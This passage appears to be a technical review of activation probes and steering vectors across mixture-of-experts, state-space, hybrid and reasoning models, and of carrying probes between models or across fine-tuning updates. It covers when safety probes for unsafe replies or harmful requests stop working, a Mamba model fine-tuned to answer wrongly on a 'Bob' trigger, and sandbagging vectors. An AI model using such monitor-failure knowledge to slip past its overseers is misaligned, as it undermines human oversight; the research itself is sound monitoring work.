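Both probes beat a baseline that used only an embedding of the task's text. The labels come from each model's own choices, so a model that chooses more consistently has less noisy labels. The correlation could therefore be higher in Qwen even if Qwen doesn't represent preferences more clearly.

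An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, repeated the probe on a third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and got a correlation of 0.915. This probe also did badly on safety-related topics, probably because the model refused about a third of the harmful requests, which made the utilities for those requests unreliable.

To steer Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of 62. With a push of 6% of the average activation length, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the push, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

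The test on Qwen was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers. A push of 5% gave no swing above 0.06 at any layer. At layer 38, where the probe was most accurate, pushes of up to twice the activation's length gave swings of 0.05 to 0.17, with no clear trend. Ten pairs are too few to measure a small effect, but they would have been enough to detect one as large as Gemma's.

Qwen's preferences may still be steerable, because the pilot tested no layers at the depths where steering mainly worked in Gemma. Those depths were between 27% and 42% of the way through the model, and the six layers tested in Qwen included one at 25% and one at 50% but none in between. Gemma had also looked hard to steer at first. In the earlier report, steering with a direction from layer 31, where the probe was best, changed choices by only about 17% on pairs where Gemma had no strong preference. Moving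 to layer 23 probably explains much of the improvement, although the pairs and the steering strength also changed.

Even Gemma doesn't depend on this direction. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The choice must therefore be able to reach the output through other directions.

The Gemma probe also kept working when a prompt gave the model another character. With an "evil" persona, the model's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual utilities, yet the probe trained on the usual utilities still predicted the persona's at 0.24. Steering with the same vector worked under all six personas, with an average swing of 0.90. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, however, its original probe scored −0.10, while a new probe reached 0.71. A fine-tuned model may therefore need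 a new probe even though its architecture hasn't changed.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen-3.5-122B differs from Gemma in family, size and architecture, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made steering fail. Gilg and colleagues suspect the architecture. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many smaller networks called experts replace the feed-forward step in a layer. A router picks a few experts for each token and the others don't run, which saves computation. *MASCing* (2026) explains that some models also have shared experts that run for every token.

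Mixture-of-experts models still have a residual stream, and researchers can read it and add vectors to it as usual. But steering may also send a token to different experts, because the router reads the same stream. The router multiplies the activation by a matrix $R$ with one row per expert, and picks the experts with the highest scores. Adding a steering vector $u$ changes these scores by $Ru$.

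For example, suppose there are two experts whose rows in $R$ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the router picks the one with the higher score. The activation (2, 1, 0) scores 2 for the first expert and 1 for the second, so it goes to the first. Adding $u = (-1, 1, 3)$ gives (1, 2, 3), which goes to the second. The steered activation then passes through a network that the model wouldn't otherwise have used for this token.

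Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, avoid this by removing the part of the vector that the router can detect:

$$u' = u - QQ^\top u$$

Here the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $R$. In the example, $u'$ is (0, 0, 3), so the steered activation is (2, 1, 3) and the router still picks the first expert. Removing the directions that affect the router usually leaves most of the vector intact. With 128 experts and a width of 2,048, there are at most 128 such directions, so a random vector would lose about 6% of its squared length.

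The change can still affect routers in later layers, because the layers in between aren't linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore make an extra pass through the model without steering and store each router's input. At selected later layers of the steered run, they keep only the changes that leave the router's scores the same as in the unsteered run.

The best evidence that routing matters comes from a controlled test on Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model. Four existing steering methods had an average success rate of 9.5%. Forcing the model to use the experts it would have picked without steering raised the rate to 51.8%.

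They also tested truthfulness on six models, using 200 questions to build the vectors and 200 others to test them. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than any false one:

| Method | Average of six models | Qwen3-30B | GPT-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary steering | 42.2 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| Mean difference, same experts | 46.5 | 50.5 | 47.5 |
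| Linear probe, same experts | 51.5 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| Fisher discriminant, same experts | 55.8 | **63.0** | **56.5** |
| Mean difference reshaped by each class's covariance, same experts | **58.6** | 62.5 | 55.0 |

Much of the improvement from 42.2 to 58.6 comes from the choice of vector, since the plain mean difference reached only 46.5. The Fisher discriminant also did much better than the mean difference, the opposite of what Sadeghi and Becker found. But Zhang and colleagues tuned the strength of each vector separately and didn't match side effects across vectors, so some vectors may have done better partly by disturbing the model more.

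Steering could have large side effects even when it kept the same experts. In a test that replaced one fact with a false one, the reshaped vector made the false version more likely than the true one in 96.3% of cases, but the model then preferred the correct answer about a neighbouring fact only 22.9% of the time, down from 85.0%.

An obvious next step is to test the preference vector in Qwen-3.5-122B while preserving the routing. If the swing stayed near zero, the router would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

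### Recurrent and state-space models

A transformer can look back at every earlier token through attention. Recurrent models instead carry a summary of the text so far, called a state, and update it at each token. State-space models such as Mamba are a recent kind of recurrent model. In simplified form, a Mamba layer computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and $D_t$ determine what the layer keeps, adds and reads out.

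Mamba also has a residual stream, to which each layer adds its output, so researchers can probe and steer either the residual stream or the state. A vector added to the residual stream changes one token's activation and reaches later tokens only through the states of later layers, whereas a vector added to the state carries over to later tokens directly. If $A_t$ is always 0.9, a vector of length 1 added to the state shrinks to 0.35 after ten tokens. If researchers add it at every token, the total approaches 10, so a strength that suits a single addition may be far too large for repeated ones.

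*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the first broad test. It applies contrastive activation addition to two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, using Panickssery and colleagues' questions about seven behaviours. For a fair comparison, it pairs the 2.8B Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. In Mamba, it had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Sycophancy barely changed in BTLM either, so Mamba's architecture probably wasn't the cause. Steering Mamba's state also worked, but steering both the state and the residual stream did only slightly better than steering one of them. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state.

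One of their examples shows how long the effect of a single change to the state can last. They subtracted RWKV's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French" and added half the difference once, just before the reply. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French.

Probing also worked well on Mamba. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned it to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered correctly, could identify the right answer in prompts with "Bob". On questions harder than those the probes were trained on, their AUROC was above 0.70, similar to the result for BTLM.

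More recent work has studied concepts rather than behaviours. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared the residual stream with the recurrent state in three generations of Mamba. To list the words that an activation or state points towards, they calculated the average effect of a small change in it on the model's final layer, rather than training a probe. They looked for concepts that are needed to answer a prompt but don't appear in it. For example, a question about the northern border of the state with the Space Needle requires the model to work out that the landmark is in Seattle.

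On such questions, Mamba-2's recovery score was 0.475 from the residual stream, 0.557 from the state and 0.679 from both, where 1 is perfect. In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned at the final token.

A probe for something that happens early in a long text might therefore work better on the state than on activations, although Wang and Reid didn't test any behaviour. The state can be much larger than an activation, which increases the storage needed and the risk of overfitting. *Lost in State Space* (2026) also distinguishes reading the raw state from reading the layer's output, which has passed through further learned steps. A study therefore needs to specify which one its probe uses.

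The best place to add a vector varied even among Mamba models. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the state and asked the model to name it, Mamba-1 named it in none of 99 trials, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99 and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101. When they inserted it into Mamba-3's residual stream instead, the model named it in 6 of 101.

They also replaced one concept with another, using directions $a$ for the old concept and $b$ for the new one. A simple formula is $x + (x \cdot a)(b - a)$, but if $x \cdot a$ is negative, it pushes away from the new concept. Using the absolute value fixes the sign:

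$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

With this method, the new concept was among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for an earlier method that swaps the two concepts. The edits differed in size, so the new method may have worked better partly because its edits were larger.

Making a model say a word is easier than making it use the concept. Steering from Brazil to Mexico on a question about the country's language should have produced "Spanish", but models often answered "Mexico". On such questions, steering only Mamba-3's state gave the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, while steering the state and the residual stream together gave it in none.

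Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use "steering" to mean multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5, which improved benchmark performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models. This may remove a bottleneck, but it doesn't push the model towards a chosen behaviour. For tendencies such as sycophancy, the evidence on recurrent models still consists mostly of the weak effects from 2024.

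### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Some newer models combine these designs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, for example, has Mamba-2 layers, attention layers and experts, which all write to one residual stream. Information from earlier tokens can arrive through the Mamba states or through the attention cache, where the model stores what it computed for those tokens. Researchers could add a steering vector to the residual stream, the Mamba states or the attention cache. Adding one to the residual stream might also change which experts run.

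Wang and Reid tested the residual stream and the states but not the cache. When they inserted a concept into Nemotron's state, the model's output named it in 93 of 99 trials. When they inserted it into the residual stream, the output never named it. Their attempts to change the answers to two-step questions with the exchange method worked in only 15 of 90 trials. These tests involved words and countries, so they provide little evidence about deception or flattery.

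### Reasoning models

A reasoning model uses one of the same architectures but is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The residual stream works as before, so the main new choice is when to read or steer. Researchers can add a vector at tokens in the prompt, the reasoning or the final answer, and steering during the reasoning can affect thousands of later tokens.

There is some evidence that results depend on when the activations are collected. In *Why2Speak*, probes applied after a model had written its reasoning were much better at predicting whether it would act than probes applied before. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that, in three instruction-tuned models, changing only which activations the vector came from made a large difference to steering. The best activations came from points where the model was about to start or continue the behaviour. The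 end of the reasoning is therefore a sensible place to try first in a reasoning model, but the steering study doesn't establish that it is the best.

The edit that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping shows that steering can change long written reasoning. The other steering results in this section provide little evidence on this, because Gilg and colleagues turned Qwen's reasoning off and Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-oss-20b on ready-made answers. Whether steering can reliably control a tendency throughout a long chain of reasoning still needs to be tested directly.

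### What to choose again on each model

Steering strength can't be copied from one model to another because activations differ so much in size. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries with an average within-class variance of about 0.01, so a typical activation is about $\sqrt{4{,}096 \times 0.01} = 6.4$ from its class average. Gemma-3-12B's vectors have 3,840 entries with a variance of 4,000 to 7,000, so the distance is roughly 3,900 to 5,200.

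Scaling the push to the length of the activations is a good starting point, but a few very large entries can make the push too large relative to the others. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and 4,000 others are about 1. The activation's length is about 1,002, so a 5% push has a length of 50. That is nearly as large as the combined length of the 4,000 ordinary entries, which is only 63. Measuring the side effect on neutral text would reveal this problem.

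Other settings also need a fresh choice:

| Setting | How it differed between models | How to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer for the probe | Task preferences were easiest to read at layer 32 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B and 38 of 48 in Qwen-3.5-122B | Cross-validate at regular depths, then compare neighbouring layers |
| Layer for steering | In Gemma, the best layer was nine layers before the best one for the probe | Steer at many depths, without large gaps |
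| Strength | A push of 5% of activation length controlled Gemma's choices but not Qwen's | Raise it gradually and stop at a fixed side effect |
| Chat template and token position | The token that ends the user's turn worked well in Gemma, while the last token before the reply was slightly better in Qwen | Use the model's own template and compare the tokens between the user's turn and the reply |
| Pooling | In Gemma, averaging over the task's tokens gave a worse preference probe than a single token after the task | Compare the last token, the mean and a rule suited to long texts |
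| Detection mask | Models split the same text into different tokens | Mark the relevant words in the text, then find their tokens again |
| Behaviour labels | GPT-OSS-120B's refusals made some preference labels unreliable | Generate and label new answers wherever the label depends on what the model does |

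## Carrying a trained probe or steering vector to another model

Refitting a probe on a new model takes little work when the labelled texts are available and their labels still hold. But the texts may be confidential, or the labels may describe what the old model did, and the new model may behave differently. Carrying over the finished probe or steering vector avoids both problems because it requires only unlabelled text. Carried probes sometimes work almost as well as probes trained on the new model, but they sometimes fail completely, and steering vectors tend to lose more of their effectiveness than probes do.

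### Why the coordinates don't match

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain why a direction from one model means nothing in another. Multiplying every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix $M$ and building $M^{-1}$ into the layers that follow changes the activations but not the model's output. For example, if $M$ swaps the first two entries, a probe that reads the first entry now gets the value that used to be in the second.

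In most language models, each layer normalises the activation before using it, which restricts $M$ to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. There are still infinitely many equivalent versions of the same model, and nothing in training makes two runs produce the same one.

Probes can fail to transfer even between models of equal width. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries, so a probe from one runs on the other without an error. Bakker and Louizos tried this with probes for multiple-choice questions and got a mean AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on the model they were trained on. Probes that detect unsafe replies also did no better than chance.

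### Two rules for a linear map

One solution is to run the same unlabelled texts through both models and fit a linear map between their activations. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations of models A and B for the same text. The forward map and the reverse map are

$$h_B \approx F h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx G h_B + c$$

where $F$ and $G$ are matrices and $b$ and $c$ are constant vectors.

A steering vector is a change in an activation. If A's activation moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the mapped activation moves by

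$$\left(F(h_A + \delta) + b\right) - \left(F h_A + b\right) = F\delta$$

so a steering vector goes through the forward map, and the constant $b$ cancels.

A probe turns an activation into a number. To use A's probe on B, we first have to convert B's activation into A's coordinates, which takes the reverse map:

$$\theta \cdot h_A \approx \theta \cdot (G h_B + c) = (G^\top\theta) \cdot h_B + \theta \cdot c$$

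The probe's direction in B is therefore $G^\top\theta$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old direction. The constant $\theta \cdot c$ shifts every score equally, which affects the threshold but not AUROC.

For example, suppose the forward map multiplies the first entry of a vector by 2 and the second by 0.5, so the reverse map multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) as a probe.

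Two activations in A, (3, 1) and (1, 3), both score 4 along (1, 1). In B they become (6, 0.5) and (2, 1.5), and both still score 4 along the probe direction (0.5, 2). Along the steering direction (2, 0.5), they would score 12.25 and 4.75, ranking the first far above the second. Steering (3, 1) by (1, 1) in A gives (4, 2), which becomes (8, 1) in B. This equals (6, 0.5) plus (2, 0.5), as the steering rule requires.

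If the map is a pure rotation, both rules give the same vector, because the transpose of the reverse map is the forward map. The rules differ only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

The formula for steering vectors in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds the map's constant, giving $F\delta + b$. This can't be right for a difference between two averages. A steering vector of zero, which should do nothing, would become $b$ and push the new model in a fixed direction. The mistake has little effect if $b$ is small, as it will be if both models' activations are centred on zero before fitting.

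### Results across three model families

Sadeghi and Becker applied both rules to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used ridge regression to fit the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, made from Wikipedia sentences and their first halves. They fitted the forward and reverse maps separately because a matrix that maps between models of different widths has no inverse. The texts used for fitting included no restaurant reviews and nothing about truthfulness.

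They then compared each carried direction with the new model's own direction. For probes, the table shows how far the carried probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5, as a share of the same excess for the new model's own probe. For steering, it shows the effect of the carried mean difference as a share of the effect of the new model's own mean difference, with side effects held equal.

| From → to | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
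|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93%. The probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases.

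This evidence is weaker than it looks. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a direction as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, one case showed a shared probe without shared steering, two showed both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

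The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a good probe can lose much of its separation with only a small drop in AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a separation $d'$ of 2.66. If it loses a third of that separation, its AUROC is still 0.895, and it retains 84% of its original advantage over chance. Measured by $d'$, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and they beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

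Part of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the other model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Nobody has tested whether a map fitted on more relevant text would close the gap.

The evidence for using the probe rule for probes and the steering rule for steering vectors is much clearer. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept at most 17% of their advantage over chance, and one ranked texts slightly worse than chance. Steering vectors carried with the probe rule had a weaker effect in all 12 cases, and those from Gemma had almost no effect.

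The difference is so clear in Gemma because its mean difference steers well but is a poor detector, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probe rule preserves what little the mean difference detects, while the steering rule preserves the direction in which it pushes activations.

A carried vector can also work when its cosine similarity with the new model's own vector is low, so low similarity is a poor reason to reject it. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean-difference vector, yet they had 70% and 72% of its effect.

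The mean difference may not be the best direction to carry to another model. For sentiment, the in-between direction at $10\tau$ steered better than the carried mean difference in all six pairs, but for truthfulness it did so in only two. Within each model, in-between directions also had their clearest advantage for sentiment.

The result was similar for labels that depend on the model, such as whether it can answer a question. Carried probes for this label kept 89% to 96% of their advantage over chance, although the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. On uncertain errors, carried steering vectors produced 30% to 79% as many extra "I don't know" answers as the new model's own vector.

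### Is a rotation enough?

A rotation is simpler than a general linear map because it can't stretch anything. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes carried by a rotation did about as well as those carried by the probe rule in 10 of the 12 cases. The two exceptions were the sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with a rotation, compared with 86% and 91% with the probe rule. They didn't test steering with a rotation.

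Murphy and Brostow carried vectors from one model to another, though for single words rather than behaviours. For each word, they computed the vector that most increases a model's tendency to write that word, at the current position or later. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation between the two models' vectors for 6,000 words, then used it to carry over the vectors for 300 other words.

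Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely and have less effect on "carburetor". Across 2,499 other words, the probability changes caused by a carried vector and by the new model's own vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.78 with an unrestricted linear map, and zero with a rotation fitted to shuffled words.

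The rotation does worse than the unrestricted map mostly because it does not allow stretching. Adding each model's own pattern of variances to the rotation raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as the unrestricted map's.

The vectors also worked on images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, and added it to a photo of a dog. The model then identified the animal as an elephant. In similar tests on photos with two identical halves, adding the vector to one half changed the answer for only that half in 92% of cases.

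These results show that models arrange words in similar ways. They are much weaker evidence about deception or sycophancy, which may differ more between models because these behaviours depend on how each company trained its model to behave. The high correlations also describe only the pattern of a vector's effects, not their strength.

### From small models to large ones

Developing a steering vector on a small model and using it on a larger one would save a lot of computing. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes this. It finds a vector in the small model by contrastive activation addition, maps it into the larger one, and tests whether it still changes the behaviour.

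*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes a similar approach within model families. It transfers probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, and steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The steering vectors change the language of the reply, and they still did so after transfer, although none of the prompts asked for another language. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the study tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so it can't show which transfers better.

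Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also used learned maps to carry steering vectors between models. Bakker and Louizos note that this approach needs a new map for every pair of models. Ten models form 90 ordered pairs.

The language of a reply is an easy test of transfer, since every multilingual model has to represent it and anyone can check the result. A small model may not show more complex behaviours. For instance, if it never underperforms on purpose, its activations can't be used to compute a sandbagging vector, and even a perfect map between the models wouldn't help.

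### Probes on distances to shared texts

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred texts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each new text by how far its activation lies from the activation of each anchor in the same model. The distance from text $x$ to anchor $a_i$ is the angle between the two activations:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

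With 300 anchors, each text is represented by a list of 300 angles, regardless of the model's width. A logistic probe trained on these lists can be used on any model that has processed the same anchors.

The method works if two models place texts at similar angles to one another. Suppose the anchors in one model have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a text has (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees to both. If a second model's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, the angles don't change, and the old probe gives the same output. If the activations are instead stretched unevenly, with the first entry doubled and the second halved, the angles become 14 and 76 degrees, and the probe may misclassify the text.

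In the main version, $g(x)$ concatenates the activations from every layer into one vector, so nobody has to match one model's layers to another's. However, the layers with the largest activation norms have the most influence on the angles, because the method doesn't rescale the activations first.

When probes from several models are available, Bakker and Louizos test each one on the other models for which they have labels, then apply the probe with the highest average score to the new model. For safety monitoring, probes from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876 on other models, while probes from Mistral-7B averaged only 0.664.

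These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models in each experiment:

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Which option is correct | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
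| Whether a maths solution will be correct, after 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

For maths, a probe carried over from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the model itself. The safety results, which matter more for monitoring, were weaker at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 10%, recall on BeaverTails fell from 82% for an anchor probe trained on the same model to 63.5% for a carried one. A 10% false-positive rate is far too high for most monitors.

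The average for correct answers includes one complete failure. On TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions, every probe carried into Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions. Across all the models and question sets, carried probes did better on models that answered more questions correctly.

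### A 1B model's probe on a 70B model

Bakker and Louizos tested the effect of size with three Llama models and general-knowledge questions with two options. The probes predicted which option was correct:

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe scored 0.948 on the 70B model, nearly as high as the 70B model's own probe and far higher than it scored on the 1B model. The 70B model probably separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly, so even an imprecise probe works well on it. Probes transferred much less well to smaller models, and both larger models' probes performed at chance on the 1B model.

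This suggests that researchers could develop some probes on a much smaller model. But the labels here don't depend on either model's behaviour, because the correct answer to a question is the same for both. Transferring a probe for the models' own unsafe or deceptive replies would be a harder test, and nobody has reported doing that across such a large gap in size.

### Where carried probes fail

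The models in these experiments were mostly Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Bakker and Louizos then applied the same probes to three models from families that had played no part in developing or choosing them. Each cell gives the carried probe's AUROC, followed by that of an anchor probe trained on the new model:

| Task | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is correct | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
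| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.85 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| Correct maths solutions | not an outside model | not an outside model | 0.52 / 0.79 |

The BeaverTails figures are very imprecise because only 1% to 5% of these models' replies were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 replies in a test set of 200. On Toxic-chat, where about a tenth of replies were unsafe, the probe transferred well to OLMo and less well to Gemma.

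The maths result for GPT-OSS is the clearest failure. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself predicted correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.79, so the model's activations contained the information, but the probe carried over from another model did no better than chance. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that its routing may have contributed. Routing alone can't explain the failure, because probes for correct options worked very well on the same model. Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the start of another model's solution.

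This failure was not visible in the unlabelled data, where the probe produced scores as usual. Only labelled solutions from GPT-OSS showed that the scores were useless.

Changing the data and the model together made some results much worse. A safety probe trained on BeaverTails, then moved to a new model and tested on Toxic-chat, scored 0.65, while one moved in the opposite direction scored 0.80. BeaverTails is a curated set of prompts, and real conversations in Toxic-chat lay further from its anchors. Mixing anchors from both sets raised recall when moving from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, but it didn't solve the problem.

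The exact anchors seem to matter less. For multiple-choice questions, 100 anchors worked about as well as 400. In another test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and matched anchors between models using only the distances among them. Only 21% of the matches were correct, but the probes still kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The wrong matches probably often paired similar texts.

Anchor probes can't be used for steering. Their weights apply to angles, so there is no single direction to add to an activation.

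### When the same model changes

Companies often update a model without changing its probes. A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's parameters, so its coordinates are similar, and an old probe is much more likely to work on it than on an unrelated model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high stakes, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Using five versions of each probe at six layers gave 2,520 comparisons.

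| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization, which is designed to keep the model's output the same, barely affected the probes, but fine-tuning made about half of them noticeably worse. Merging the LoRA changes into the model's weights gave practically the same results as keeping them separate, so the changes themselves make the probes worse.

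The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with 57% losing at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8% of the probes for requests to refuse. AUROC understates how much worse a probe performs as a monitor. For the high-stakes probes, the median loss was only 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The old probes failed because the activations had shifted, but the updated models usually still encoded the information. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

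### Repairing a probe without labels

If the activations have moved in a simple way, a map can move them back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the model before and after each update and fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores $A h'$ instead of the new activation $h'$. When $A$ is linear,

$$\theta \cdot (A h') = (A^\top\theta) \cdot h'$$

which is the rule for carrying a probe between models, with the updated model as the new one.

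Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired it in the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but average recovery was much higher. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes much worse.

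This is good evidence that much of the loss was due to a simple transformation of the activation space, but it comes from two fairly small models and light fine-tuning. Moving the activations back can't fix a probe if the model's preferences have changed, as in the Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned to be a sadist.

Anchor probes may need less repair. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's procedure for requests that a model should refuse, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of answers and refusals. These are the average losses, in AUROC:

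| Model | Ordinary probes | Anchor probes, six layers joined | Anchor probes, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.07 to 0.13 |

The stability may come from joining the six layers rather than from the anchors. In the 7B model, anchor probes on single layers did no better than ordinary probes, and mostly did worse. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six layers would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

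These losses are also larger than expected from Duan's results, where refusal probes were the most stable of the four kinds. Both experiments used the same prompts and layers of Qwen2.5-7B but different fine-tuning data, so a probe that still works after one update may fail after another.

### A procedure for reusing a direction

1. Check whether refitting is possible. If the labelled texts are available and their labels don't depend on the old model's answers, run them through the new model and fit a new direction.
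2. Otherwise, collect unlabelled text. A linear map needs roughly 10,000 texts run through both models, and some of them should resemble the texts the probe will monitor. Anchor probes need 100 to 600 anchors. To repair a probe after an update, save activations from the old model before replacing it.
3. Fit the forward and reverse maps separately, with a ridge penalty. Measure how much of the variance they explain on held-out texts about the behaviour, not just on neutral ones.
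4. Carry a steering vector through the forward map without its constant. Carry a probe through the transpose of the reverse map. With anchor probes from several models, pick the one that works best on the other models.
5. Set a new threshold using harmless conversations from the new model. This requires no examples of the behaviour.
6. Label a small test set from the new model. With 50 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. That is enough to catch a failure like the one on GPT-OSS, though not to measure recall at a low false-positive rate.
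7. Choose the steering strength again, and test the carried vector as thoroughly as a new one.
8. After quantization, spot-check a few probes. After any fine-tuning, test all of them, starting with those for narrow properties such as personal information, and try a map back to the old activations first.
9. Train a new probe if the carried or repaired one still misses too much on the labelled test set, or if the update was meant to change the behaviour that the probe detects.
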